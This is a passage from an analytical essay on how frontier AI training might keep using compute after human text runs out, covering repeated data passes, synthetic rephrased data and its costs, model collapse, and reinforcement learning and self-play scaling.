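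N^(α+γ) = (α × a × Dᵟ)/(γ × c).

For a fixed amount of data, there is a best model size, and a bigger model is worse however long it trains. In a small test on images of handwritten digits, the best size for 60,000 images was around 250,000 parameters.

This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result that loss keeps falling as models grow, because Bryant and Liu hold the training recipe fixed, including the regularisation, while Kim and colleagues adjust it for each model size. With a fixed recipe, making the model larger eventually stops helping. A better recipe raises the size at which that happens, perhaps by a lot.

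### How much compute, for how much lower loss

An efficient single-pass run on 200 million tokens would use a model with 10 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' best single model had 140 times as many parameters and was trained for eight passes, which took about 1,100 times the compute. Their ensemble of five used about 11,000 times as much compute as the efficient run, if each member was trained for sixteen passes, as their rule for ensembles implies. Lovelace and colleagues' best run on 500 million tokens used about 400 times the compute of an efficient single pass, and the loss was still falling.

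If the same multiples applied to the 100 trillion tokens of useful web text, pretraining could keep using more compute for years after the text ran out. At the present growth rate of fivefold a year, it would take 1.7 years to go from an efficient single pass to four passes with a model four times larger, which uses 16 times the compute. A 400-fold increase in compute would take 3.7 years, and an 1,100-fold increase would take 4.4.

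The improvement per unit of compute drops quickly, though.

| Change | Compute multiplied by | Equivalent to multiplying the text by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass to 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 4 passes to 16 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 16 passes to 40 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Best single model to ensemble of five | about 10 | 1.8 |
| Adding masked copies | about 2 | 1.3 |

The first three rows use Muennighoff and colleagues' formula with the model size held fixed, so they leave out overfitting. For comparison, a developer with ten times the compute and plenty of new text would use about 3.2 times as much text and train a larger model. The ensemble's gain is equivalent to having 1.8 times as much text.

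Kim and colleagues estimate from their fits that loss cannot fall below about 1.9, however much text is used. The ordinary recipe ended 1.85 above that floor. With unlimited compute, their methods would reduce the gap to about 1.27 on the same text, removing nearly a third of the avoidable loss. Even small differences in loss can matter, since the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher was only about 0.02.

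### From millions of tokens to trillions

The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. Kim and colleagues checked their results on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and 100 trillion is more than 60,000 times that. Their fitted curves fall at nearly the same rate for every recipe, which would mean the gains persist for larger datasets, but each curve was fitted to results from only four amounts of text.

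Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found signs that the gains shrink. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion different tokens, and measured how much new text the repeated text could replace. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they found an upper limit of U × (1 + R*). In their fit, however, R* is not a constant. It falls as the model gets larger and as it gets more tokens per parameter:

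R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41),

where the natural logarithm of K is 10.93 and D counts only different tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 19 for the smallest of these models and 4 for the largest. For a model of 3 billion parameters the formula gives 2, and Qin and colleagues say that the familiar advice to make four passes holds only at around that size.

A model matched to 100 trillion tokens would have 5 trillion parameters. The formula then gives an R* of 0.1, so any number of repeat passes would be worth at most 10% more text. The ceiling on efficient compute would fall from 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to less than 4 × 10²⁷. This extrapolates the fit by a factor of more than 8,000 in model size, and the uncertainty in the exponents alone would change the answer a great deal.

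Lovelace and colleagues' penalty gives equally erratic results when extrapolated that far. When the same 5-trillion-parameter model makes four passes over the data, the simple version of the penalty adds 0.0035 to the loss and the longer version adds 0.27, nearly eighty times as much. With the constants for strong weight decay, the longer version adds less than 0.0001. The versions agree well enough on small models, but Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their exponents at the frontier.

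One larger run provides a partial check on these formulas. In Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, making four passes over the same text instead of reading new text raised the loss by 0.5%, or roughly 0.01. For that run, Lovelace and colleagues' simple formula predicts an increase of 0.014, their longer formula 0.038, and Qin and colleagues' formula about 0.04. The comparison is loose because the text, tokens and model design all differed between the studies. Still, the last two formulas overestimated the increase by a factor of three or four for a model well beyond the size of those they were fitted to, which is some reason to doubt their predictions for much larger models.

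Some other differences between datasets seem to matter less. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 passes was best whether or not they first removed duplicates from the text. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered collection of educational pages, the penalty constant changed by only 5%.

Four passes over the data with a correspondingly larger model therefore seem a reasonable but uncertain central assumption for frontier training, because nobody has published a controlled test near that scale. The multiples of several hundred or more come only from tiny datasets.

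### Compute that can be used and compute worth buying

Comparing its cost with that of the alternatives gives a rough test of whether the extra compute is worth buying. On Nesov's figure of $140 billion for a system that can do a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a system for a single efficient pass over 100 trillion tokens would cost about $8 billion. Moving from one pass to four would cost roughly $130 billion more. If Muennighoff and colleagues' formula holds, this would improve the model as much as another 270 trillion tokens of new text. Paying writers for even a third as much text would cost more, so compute would be cheaper. If Qin and colleagues' formula holds, the same $130 billion would add almost no effective data, although the larger model would still help somewhat.

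A run with 1,100 times the compute of a single pass would need a system costing about $9 trillion. If price-performance keeps improving at the current rate, that system would still cost around $1.6 trillion in 4.4 years. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, multiplying compute by that much helped about as much as doubling the text. Hiring people to write another 100 trillion tokens would probably cost less, and nobody is proposing either. Pretraining on a fixed body of text could therefore use far more hardware than anyone is likely to buy for it.

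These comparisons assume that developers want the improvement. Bryant and Liu show how to divide a budget between data and compute for the lowest loss, and as data gets more expensive, the best split under their method shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes. Their method can't determine how large the budget should be, because that depends on what customers will pay for a better model. Larger models also cost more to serve, which weakens the case for spending on size unless distillation works as well at the frontier as it did with 300 million parameters.

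The methods can already help in specialised subjects, where training data is short now. Kim and colleagues continued the training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for several passes, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens. But one pass over all 73 billion tokens takes only about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than three millionths of Grok 4's training compute. A developer could use a thousand times as much with little effect on its hardware spending.

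## Can models write their own training data, and what does it cost?

A developer that runs out of new text can also have a model write some. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of language-model training. Both writing the text and training on it use compute. The amount of compute and the value of the text vary enormously with the method.

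### Where the information comes from

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for instance as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. A fact that a blogger mentions in passing might become an explicit question with an answer. The facts come mainly from the document, though the model may add some it learned in training.

In seeded generation, the model gets only a topic or a few keywords and writes something like a textbook chapter. Everything beyond the seed comes from the model's memory, including any mistakes. If the developer already has the text that the model learned from, the generated text adds no new facts, but it may state the existing ones in fewer words. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested that idea on models with a billion parameters. Models trained only on good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 tests. Replacing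 half of the training tokens with generated textbooks, stories and blog posts raised the average to 47.1%, while using plain summaries of the same web text instead raised it to 46.7%. Most of the benefit of the generated textbooks may therefore have come from condensing.

A student model distilled from a stronger teacher gains what the teacher learned from data or compute that the student lacked, which helps a developer that is behind catch up. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from unless it builds one, such as the ensembles described in the previous section. Still, Kim and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter model trained on the output of a teacher of the same size reached a lower loss than its teacher. The teacher's output added no new facts, so the extra compute must have extracted more from the same text.

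The last method is to generate many candidates and keep those that pass a check, such as whether a program runs or whether software can verify a proof. The check adds information that the generator didn't have. If one candidate in ten passes, the selection adds about 3.3 bits per accepted text (log₂ 10), far less than a page of new writing contains. The method needs a cheap and reliable way to recognise a right answer, and it can't provide information about events after the model's training. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to score a model's attempts.

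### What a generated token costs

Writing a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generator, compared with the usual 6 per parameter of the student for training on it. Suppose the student has N parameters and the generator G, the developer keeps a share a of the output, and each kept token serves k times in training, whether in several passes or for several models. The compute per training token is then

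6 × N + 2 × G/(a × k).

A token found on the web costs only the 6 × N, so a synthetic token costs

1 + G/(3 × N × a × k)

times as much. If generator and student are the same size and one sample in ten survives, each useful token costs 20 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter, or 4.3 times as much as a found one.

| Size of generator compared with student | Share kept | Times used | Cost compared with a found token |
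|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 in 10 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Same | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Same | All | 1 | 1.3 |
| Same | 1 in 10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Ten times larger | 1 in 10 | 1 | 34 |
| Ten times larger | 1 in 10 | 4 | 9.3 |
| A hundredth | All | 1 | 1.003 |

The formula leaves out the compute used to check the output and to read the prompt. A model that reads a page and rephrases it at the same length uses about twice the compute shown, which would raise the 1.3 in the table to 1.7.

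Counting FLOP also understates the hardware needed for generation. Niklaus and colleagues' generator had 1.7 billion parameters and wrote about 9,200 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 chip. That comes to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about 3% of the chip's peak, though this figure omits the computation used to read the input text. A model writes one token after another, so the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Training processes whole passages at once and often uses a third or more of the peak. If generation used chips a tenth as efficiently as training, the figure of 4.3 would rise to about 34 when measured in chip-hours instead of FLOP.

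Rephrasing existing text is cheap because small models do it well. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 hours. Writing another 100 trillion tokens, as much as the web's stock of useful text, would take about 3 million hours at FinePhrase's rate and 90 million at REWIRE's. At $2 an hour, that would cost between $6 million and $180 million. Even the higher figure is only about 0.4% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026.

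Generating text and checking it can take far more compute than rephrasing. If one in ten tokens passed the check, a generator with 5 trillion parameters (the efficient size for 100 trillion tokens) would use 10²⁸ FLOP just to write enough text to yield 100 trillion useful tokens. That is more than three times the compute of an efficient single pass over the web's useful text. The FinePhrase generator would need only 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP to produce 100 trillion tokens by rephrasing, about 30,000 times less. Developers can use their chips to make synthetic data, but the effect on hardware spending depends heavily on the method. It is also doubtful that there are enough checkable problems to fill 100 trillion tokens.

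### What developers say they do

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Trinity Large is a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of computer code. If all the synthetic tokens went into the mix, they made up about 40% of it.

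Training Trinity Large took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula. A generator with 8 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens. So even a project that relied this heavily on synthetic text probably used only about a tenth as much compute to generate text as to train the model, before accounting for the lower efficiency of generation.

Larger developers disclose less. DatologyAI says the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported substantial use of rephrasing or clear gains from it. But the company sells this kind of data and gives no amounts, so its list shows at most that the practice is common. The team behind Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens, according to Niklaus and colleagues.

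### What synthetic text adds to human text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks, or mixtures. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as web text alone to reach the same loss. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

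The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, however. Part of the gain from rewriting bad pages might be available more cheaply by throwing them away. Niklaus and colleagues compared their data with DCLM, a carefully filtered collection, and the gains were still there. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over twelve tests. DCLM gave 13.8 points. A half-and-half mixture of good web text and pages rewritten as mathematics problems gave 15.3, and the best version of FinePhrase gave 17.2. (The scores are low because the models are small and trained briefly.)

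Niklaus and colleagues found that low-quality web pages were useful training data once rewritten. A model trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.8 points. When they replaced half of that text with rewritten versions of the pages a filter had rated worst, the score rose to 13.0. Developers normally discard most of the web, so rephrasing could make some of that text usable.

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%, while scores in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments peaked at 60% to 80%. Much of the gap is probably because the two groups measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary human writing, and training on a lot of synthetic text makes a model worse at that. Niklaus and colleagues used tests, many of which consist of questions and answers, much like the synthetic text. They warn that matching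 a test's format more closely is not the same as improving the data. Their table-format data raised scores on a reading test by almost 19 points but lowered them on a test of everyday common sense.

Most of these experiments compared mixtures of equal length without asking what happens when human text runs out. DatologyAI did ask, with a budget of 20 billion training tokens:

| Training text | Average on 14 tests |
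|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens plus model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens plus DatologyAI's own synthetic data | 50.4% |

On these numbers, well-made synthetic text is worth more than an equal amount of new web text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, got a smaller gain against a tougher baseline. They again used 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model, which had a loss of 3.55 with well-tuned regularisation. Adding 32 rephrasings of each document by Llama 3.1 8B to the training data lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text. Further rephrasing seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised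 the data multiple to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting model-written reasoning that leads from one piece to the next raised it to 1.80.

Writing those 32 versions took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly ten times the compute needed for sixteen passes of the student over the original text. At that scale, producing even a little synthetic data takes a lot of compute, mainly because the generator was 27 times the size of the student. But a frontier student would be much larger than any generator it would make sense to use.

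### Is the gain just borrowed knowledge?

These results may arise partly because the rewriting model adds information from its own training to the text. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on around 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student model in Kim and colleagues' experiment. DatologyAI concedes that this added information could explain why model-written continuations did as well as real text. A frontier developer couldn't expect the same benefit, because its new model would already be trained on everything its rephraser was trained on.

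Results from generators of different sizes count against this explanation. If leaked knowledge accounted for most of the gain, bigger generators, which store more knowledge, should write better training data. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no better than text from the 8-billion version, and in one style it was worse. Niklaus and colleagues tried generators from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, moving from the smallest generator to one with a billion parameters added 2.5 points, and moving to 12 billion added another 0.2. So the change of form seems to account for most of the gain from rephrasing, though nobody has tested this directly, with a generator trained on exactly the same text as the student.

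Another worry is that paraphrasing helps less as models grow. Qin and colleagues fitted their formula for repeated text to paraphrases as well. For models under about 50 million parameters, paraphrasing was worth more than repeating the text. At 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, no amount of paraphrasing was worth more than about 70% extra text, and repetition did better. At 7 billion parameters, the formula gives a limit of 3%.

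That last figure is an extrapolation to more than ten times the largest model they trained, and it fits poorly with DatologyAI's results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on DatologyAI's synthetic data averaged 63.7% on its tests, against 56.6% for one trained on web text alone. A 1-billion-parameter model gained about as much. The comparisons differ, though. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out web text and paraphrased only documents the student model also read, while DatologyAI used test scores and started from better documents than its web baseline contained. Kang and colleagues also found that synthetic text became somewhat less favourable in larger models. I think a modest gain for frontier models is more likely than a large one or none.

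### Model collapse

Some researchers feared that training on model output would do lasting damage to models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The models got steadily worse, and the later ones produced repetitive or nonsensical text. The damage was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each training set.

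Rare material is lost first. If a fact appears on average once in a dataset of a given size, a fresh sample of that size has a 37% chance of omitting it. The next model is then not trained on it, and no later model can recover it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their human data after each generation. They repeated the experiment with small language models. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when they added the output to everything collected so far.

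They also worked out a simple case, linear regression, where the difference is exact. If V is the error of a model trained on the original data, then after n generations of replacement the error is n × V, which grows without limit. With accumulation, it stays below

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = V × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × V.

Because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, its errors do less and less harm. But the training set grows every generation, so avoiding collapse this way takes more compute.

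Later tests have had mixed results. Kang and colleagues cite experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues in which making even 1% of the training data synthetic harmed a model with 124 million parameters. In their own, much larger runs, mixing rephrased text with web text caused no such harm. They estimated that, with unlimited model size and data, nearly every dataset containing synthetic text would give a lower loss than web text alone. Generated textbooks did raise the loss in ways that fit the collapse predictions, especially with small data budgets.

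Losing variety can make training data worse within a single generation too. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of the same size to turn web pages into mathematics problems. In a sample of 1,000, Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. But SmolLM2's text made better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings.

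Collapse therefore looks avoidable for a developer that keeps its human text and rephrases it. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, and no comparable public test covers many generations at pretraining scale.

### More compute or less?

Good synthetic data saves compute for a developer with a fixed performance target. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match what the same model achieved with 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. That cuts training compute from 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²¹. Synthetic text made up 40% of the mixture, and generating it with a model of the same size adds only about 0.15 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the total saving is about 85%. The model needed 7.7 times fewer tokens than with the web text, but only 2.7 times fewer than with Nvidia's synthetic data, a stronger baseline.

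Better data also makes models cheaper to serve. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's data averaged 60.8%, compared with 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on generated textbooks and web text. The smaller model needs three-eighths as much compute per token. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's data scored 63.7%, so a developer that wants the best model still has a reason to pay for the larger one. Whether such savings reduce total spending depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper.

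Synthetic data makes larger training runs worthwhile for a developer that is short of text. Kim and colleagues' gains of 1.48 to 1.80 would raise the limit on efficient compute by the square of those figures, a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. At the current growth rate of training compute, developers would reach that limit six to nine months later.

The best mix of synthetic and human text gives another estimate. If 30% of the mix can be synthetic and each synthetic token is as good as a new human one, the same human text supports 1.4 times as many tokens and twice the compute, or about five months of compute growth. At 80%, it supports five times as many tokens and 25 times the compute, or two years of growth. Both estimates are probably too high, since they count every rewritten page as new.

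Nearly all of that extra compute would go into training on the text rather than writing it. Generating text would become a large part of hardware spending only if developers used big models to write many attempts, discarded most of them, and had enough problems with answers that a machine can check.

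## Can self-play and reinforcement learning replace human data?

Go and chess programs have reached superhuman strength without any human examples, by playing against themselves. Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Both methods use compute to generate training data, so they could in principle keep chips in use after human-written text runs out.

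### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from the games of human experts, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a new version, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It had only the rules built in and began by playing random moves.

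Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 steps. Each step follows a promising line of play to a new position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. Moves that keep leading to good positions get more of the later steps. Each move's share of the steps becomes its new probability, and these new probabilities are usually much better than the network's first guess.

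After the game, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

for each position, plus a small weight-decay term. Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, p is the network's probability for a move and π is the search's. The network thus learns to guess at once what previously took a search to find. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves still.

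After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human experts' games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, though its network rated only 3,055 without search. A program of the same design that also used human data rated 4,858, so the human data gave no advantage in Go.

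Playing the games took over 300 times as much compute as learning from them, assuming a game lasts about 200 moves. At that length, the three-day run produced about a billion positions, each of which took 1,600 evaluations by the network. Training used each position about one and a half times on average, and each use took as much compute as three evaluations.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. They used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

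Board games suit self-play unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate any number of games. It can also score each game automatically and with certainty. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, and the games don't become too easy or too hard. Few of the tasks people want a language model to do have even two of these three features.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

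Mathematics and programming come closest, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made the method widely known. A pretrained model gets a problem and writes a group of rollouts (complete attempts), often thousands of tokens long. The checker gives each a score r, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then calculates how far each rollout was above or below the group's average:

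advantage = (r − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training program makes every token in the correct rollouts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But if all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute it used.

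DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model to produce R1-Zero, which reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on them along with non-reasoning material. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. Human data was still necessary because the process started from a model pretrained on human text, but the set of readable reasoning examples added at the start was very small.

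A rollout token takes 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 to generate and 6 to train on. If chips are a tenth as efficient at generating tokens as at training, as in the estimate for synthetic data above, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about three times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining.

### How far the returns go

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what more compute buys. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others. The share of test problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

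R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the longest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

In the study's best recipe, B was about 2, so the formula gives 50% of the possible gain at M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. With a given model and set of problems, additional chips therefore soon add little to reinforcement learning, much as they do when training on repeated text. The longest run also repeated its problems. Its 7,400 training steps would have taken it through them nearly seven times at the study's standard batch size, and it used larger batches, so it made even more passes.

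Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final level. Model size had the most striking effect. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters did better than one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. That makes bigger models attractive, but they first need pretraining, which is subject to the text shortage.

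Later work supports a simpler rule for the range of compute most researchers can afford. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that each doubling of compute improves performance by about the same amount. This is compatible with an S-curve, whose middle looks nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The paper's predictions for twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size also grows predictably with compute in reinforcement learning outside language models.

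None of these curves extends to frontier budgets. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, enough to complete Khatri and colleagues' longest run in about an hour. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would need the curves to hold far beyond a single doubling.

### Catching up with pretraining

Reinforcement learning started out as a small part of training. For R1-Zero, it took 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost $200,000 at $2 an hour. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its first two reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

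According to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point. Developers seldom disclose how they split compute between the two, and the leading ones seem not to have published the split for their 2026 models.

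If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, and pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, pretraining would reach the limit set by the supply of text in late 2028, about five months later than estimated above.

While reinforcement learning is small, a developer can expand it enormously without buying many more chips. Suppose it starts at 10% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year, while pretraining stands still for lack of text:

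| Year | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Reinforcement learning matches pretraining within a year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold, the developer spends only 22% more on training that year. If reinforcement learning had started at 1%, total training compute would have risen by 9% and spending would have fallen by more than a quarter. So the early growth in reinforcement learning, though rapid, was much too small to sustain hardware spending by itself.

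After the first year, the table's tenfold growth soon requires the total budget to grow nearly tenfold every year. If total training compute instead grows fivefold a year, reinforcement learning can grow ninefold in the second year, 5.4-fold in the third, and hardly faster than the total after that. From then on, reinforcement learning can make up for flat pretraining, and spending keeps rising as long as the developer thinks the results justify a bigger budget.

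Experiments add to the computing required. Khatri and colleagues' study took more than 400,000 chip-hours in total, about four times as many as its longest run.

### How little a rollout reveals

Ord argues that the results will soon stop justifying the cost. His main evidence is a chart OpenAI published with o1, which shows scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord estimates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, as a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

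Ord then compares this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step would take about 1,000 times as much compute for answering. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does. Such an increase was affordable when reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training budget, but it isn't once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining.

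His earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), offers an explanation based on how much information a model gets from each token. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. Even late in training, when it can already predict much of the text, a token carries about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score carries at most 1 bit, however long the rollout was. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for a task that takes a million. The score carries a full bit only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08.

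Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it learns. He adds that scoring partial success would give more information per rollout, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

In an online discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, one reader pointed out that Ord's explanation doesn't match the evidence. If reinforcement learning always needed, say, 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would be further to the right but equally steep. The curve is flatter only if the inefficiency gets worse during training. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite give the right shape, but noted that rollouts get longer as training goes on. In R1-Zero's training, they grew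 steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The reader guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute (100 to the power of 1.5 to 2), while Ord's estimate implies a million-fold increase (100 to the power of 3).

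The empirical estimate is also shaky. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and that the slopes are based on few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their best recipe had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so Epoch AI expects efficiency has improved a good deal since. The million-fold figure multiplies several rough estimates, so it is probably a poor guide to budgets in 2026. Ord's comparison of slopes is more convincing, because it held for both o1 and o3.

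Poor returns on compute can increase spending on chips. If the next improvement takes ten times the compute, a developer that still wants it has to buy more chips than it would with an efficient method. Poor returns could reduce spending only when the improvement is no longer worth the price.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning might also stop helping because it can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds, so it may mostly bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a test of this by researchers at Tsinghua University (Yue and colleagues, 2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models did better after reinforcement learning when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending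 on the test. More training did not raise the number of attempts at which this happened.

For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with eight or more attempts at each problem, the original model solves more of them on average. With 400, it almost always solves both, while the trained model never solves the second.

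Nesov also cites a study in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked examples improved models about as much as reinforcement learning did. If so few examples are enough, the models presumably had the ability already. He concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning might create new abilities with more compute, as it did for AlphaZero, but that nobody had publicly shown this for language models.

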